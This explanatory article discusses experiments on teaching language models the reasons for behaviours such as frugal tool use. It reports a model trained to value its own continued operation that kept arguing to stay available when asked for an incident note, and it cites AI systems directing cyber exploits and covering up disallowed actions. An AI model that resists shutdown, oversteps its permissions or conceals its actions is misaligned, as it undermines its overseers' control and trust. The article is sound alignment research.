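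Neither idea explains all the results. The weakest neutral sentences were just as fixed as the others, yet added only 11 points. The policy's content clearly matters, since the policy beat the best neutral sentence by 32 points and the worst by 73, but the size of its effect depends heavily on which neutral sentence researchers use as the control.

The policy also gives no reason why anyone would want a box. It only tells the model what to do, and the word "always" extends the habit beyond maths. De la Fuente and Conmy call it a deliberately weak stand-in for the explanations in Anthropic's experiments. The equivalent for an agent would be "I always use as few searches as I can", with no mention of money, waiting or waste.

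### Replacing one reason with another

De la Fuente and Conmy used fuller explanations in two further experiments. In both, GPT-4.1 wrote responses from a short statement of principles, then rewrote them to make the reasoning more explicit. A third, "stripped" version kept the rewrite's recommendation but replaced the characteristic reasons with ordinary practical ones. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version.

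The first experiment concerned animal welfare. Training covered 500 questions about food, pets, wildlife and similar subjects, with five responses to each. When the question is whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside, all three versions of the response recommend moving it. The rewrite explains that spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while the stripped response mentions pest control and avoiding a mess.

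On 200 new prompts, models trained on the first two versions showed more concern for animals than either the stripped model or the untrained one. But they didn't bring animals into every answer. When a user asked for help setting up automated tests for a software project, the trained model gave a normal technical answer.

This result supports the idea that the content of a reason affects what a model learns, because the recommended actions matched. But a judge scored each response for concern about animal welfare, and a model trained on sentences about suffering will tend to write more of them, so the measure favours this result. The scores don't distinguish a model that gives kinder advice from one that gives the same advice with more moral language.

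An agent could learn to say that it avoids waste while making as many searches as before. This is easy to miss, so a test of thrift should count the searches.

The second experiment trained the model to treat its own continued operation as worth protecting. An auditor model then talked with it in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one, the model worked at a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available. The most explicit rewrite again produced the strongest behaviour.

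The stripped version was a weaker control here. It removed the model's personal stake but still gave reasons to keep the system running, often the same ones. For example, the rewrite expresses a wish to go on answering questions, while the stripped response calls it useful for the system to do so, and both mention the loss of established context. The stripped responses also came from a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, so they may have differed in style too. The experiment therefore compares a strong personal argument with a milder impersonal one, and provides little evidence about what happens when training gives no reason at all.

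A similar comparison would work well for cost penalties. Three sets of responses could contain identical searches and answers, each stopping after two searches. The stated reason for stopping would be that other people need the server in the first set and that the evidence is already sufficient in the second. The third set would give no reason.

### The price of borrowed explanations

The effect also depends on which model writes the reasons. de la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model itself rewrite the same initial responses. Training on GPT-4.1's versions taught Qwen the traits more strongly but reduced its accuracy more on GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen scored about 73% to 74% before training. In a follow-up with several writers, it scored 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1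 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

Using a stronger writer didn't prevent the loss. Rewrites from a larger Qwen model did little more harm than the student's own, which suggests that the harm comes from text unlike what the student would write. The loss didn't appear on every test, and results on general-knowledge questions didn't clearly differ between writers.

Suppose an agent trained on another model's explanations searches less and gets more questions wrong. The explanations may have taught it to search too little, or training on unfamiliar text may have damaged its reasoning. In the second case, researchers could wrongly blame the errors on too little searching. They could help separate these causes by giving the trained and untrained agents the same search results and comparing their answers.

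### How long the lesson lasts

Models often go through more training after learning a behaviour, and that training can undo it. de la Fuente and Conmy tested this with two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to adopt a philosophy of impermanence, partly to make them less inclined to protect themselves. One had been trained only to imitate suitable responses. The other had also gone through model spec midtraining, in which a model first learns the content of the document that specifies its behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

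Both versions then received more supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own answers to ordinary requests. At the worst point, the version trained only to imitate responses had lost 88% of its improvement on tests of murder and data theft in fictional scenarios, compared with 39% for the version first trained on the documents. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

Ordinary answers did less damage when the researchers mixed them in from the start. In a related set of runs, mixing them in this way kept misconduct at 4% and restored GPQA accuracy to 69%, close to the untrained model's 70%. Adding them afterwards also restored accuracy but brought back much of the misconduct. A developer who wants a model to stay frugal would therefore do better to mix frugal and ordinary examples throughout training than to train on frugal examples first and ordinary ones later.

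Even when good conduct survives, it may hold only in a narrow range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the test-like dilemmas improved test scores but not results on separate audits. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one scenario when the AI's name wasn't Claude. The researchers got their best figures after trying many variants of the data. The 3% result came from the most successful instruction, so a developer's first attempt at explaining thrift will probably do worse.

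Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Such incidents can have many causes, but they are a reason not to rely only on scores from fictional dilemmas.

The reasons a model writes down may also have less effect on its choices if more of the decision happens before any text appears. The model could then learn the explanation as a way of presenting its choice. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the model gave its explanations to users with its separate thinking mode turned off. None of these experiments tests whether learning to explain a choice changes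 the presentation more than the choice.

### An agent with free credits

Suppose a developer trains two agents on the same frugal work, but the training responses give different reasons for being frugal. The first agent learns to write "Calls cost the user money", and the second learns to write "I take no more than the task needs". Both reasons support the same behaviour during training.

Later, each agent has to compare prices from 20 suppliers, which takes about 40 calls. The platform offers it 500 computing credits that cost the user nothing and expire at midnight. Each call uses one credit.

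The first agent's reason no longer gives it grounds to limit its calls, so it could check every price ten times and still act consistently with what it learned. The second agent's reason still applies, because the task needs about 40 calls no matter who pays for them.

The content of a reason therefore sets where it applies. Here is what four reasons would imply in three situations:

| Reason given in training | Prompt silent about cost | Free credits | Unused private server overnight |
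|---|---|---|---|
| Calls cost the user money | Restraint, if the agent assumes the user pays | No restraint | Little restraint |
| Other people are waiting for the server | Restraint, if the agent assumes the server is shared | Depends on whose server it is | No restraint |
| The user is waiting for an answer | Probably restraint | Probably restraint | No restraint |
| Take no more than the task needs | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |

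The agent's behavior is harder to predict in the silent setting than with free credits, because the prompt doesn't say whether anyone is paying. An agent that has learned about users' bills might reasonably assume that somebody is. In that case, the first and last reasons could look equally durable in a test with only silent prompts, and the difference would appear when a user mentioned that calls were free.

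Real agents may not follow the logic of their reasons. In the boxing experiment, a sentence unrelated to boxes still spread the habit. If the habit of making few calls spreads in the same way, both agents might stop at 40, because each has learned to start its work with a familiar sentence and then limit its calls. Training a third agent with a neutral sentence would show how much of this restraint comes from having any such sentence. A fourth could learn "I always make as few calls as I can", to separate the effect of stating a policy from the effect of giving a reason for it.

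Exceptions may be harder to teach than rules. De la Fuente and Conmy gave six open models policies at the start of their answers to box only some kinds of answer, such as maths or gift ideas. All six boxed more in the categories the policy named, but some still boxed maths answers when the policy excluded maths. The models weren't trained on these policies, so this is only weak evidence, but a developer who writes "save calls, except when they are free" may find that the exception works less well than the rule.

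#### When a broad reason goes too far

A reason that applies everywhere can also hold an agent back when it should do more. To follow "Take no more than the task needs", the agent must judge what the task needs, and it may judge badly. In the worked example at the start, one search gives a 75% chance of a correct answer and three give 90%. An agent that judges one search to be enough will give up 15 percentage points of accuracy even when the other two searches are free.

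The mistake is more serious when the first result looks complete. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, an agent might find an old page that lists no interaction and conclude that the task needs nothing more. A second search could have found a recent warning. The agent would have followed its principle as it understood it, and its explanation might sound sensible to the user.

A model that learns to be thrifty in general could also save resources that the developer never meant it to save. An agent trained to save searches might run fewer tests on its code, read only the first page of a contract, or leave out an explanation the user needs. Thrift doesn't always spread this way, since Wu and colleagues' models became briefer without taking fewer steps with tools. But their training didn't include a reason that applies to both words and tool calls, as "waste is bad" does.

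In the animal-welfare result, the model left animals out of its technical answers, which offers some reassurance that a model can learn a reason without applying it to unrelated subjects. But thrift, as a general principle about using less, is relevant to nearly every subject.

A better reason would also include the harm of doing too little. For example, an agent might learn that needless calls waste other people's resources and that a wrong answer wastes the user's time. The training responses would need to show the agent acting on both concerns, including cases where it explains why it is making a fourth search. If every example ended early, the agent might learn that weighing the two concerns always means stopping.

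#### When words are what the agent pays for

Another problem with writing reasons into responses is that a cost penalty based on length also counts the reason's tokens. L1 deducts 0.0003 points for each token over the target, so a 30-token explanation of why brevity matters loses 0.009 points in a response that is already too long. The deduction is very small, but if two correct attempts are otherwise equal, GRPO favours the one without the explanation. Over many training steps, the model could stop writing it.

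A token penalty would keep answers short during training, but any restraint that depended on the agent writing out its reason might disappear afterwards. A search penalty doesn't create pressure to leave out the explanation, because explaining doesn't increase the penalty. Developers who penalize tokens could exclude a short explanation from the count, or put the reason in documents, where the model doesn't have to repeat it.
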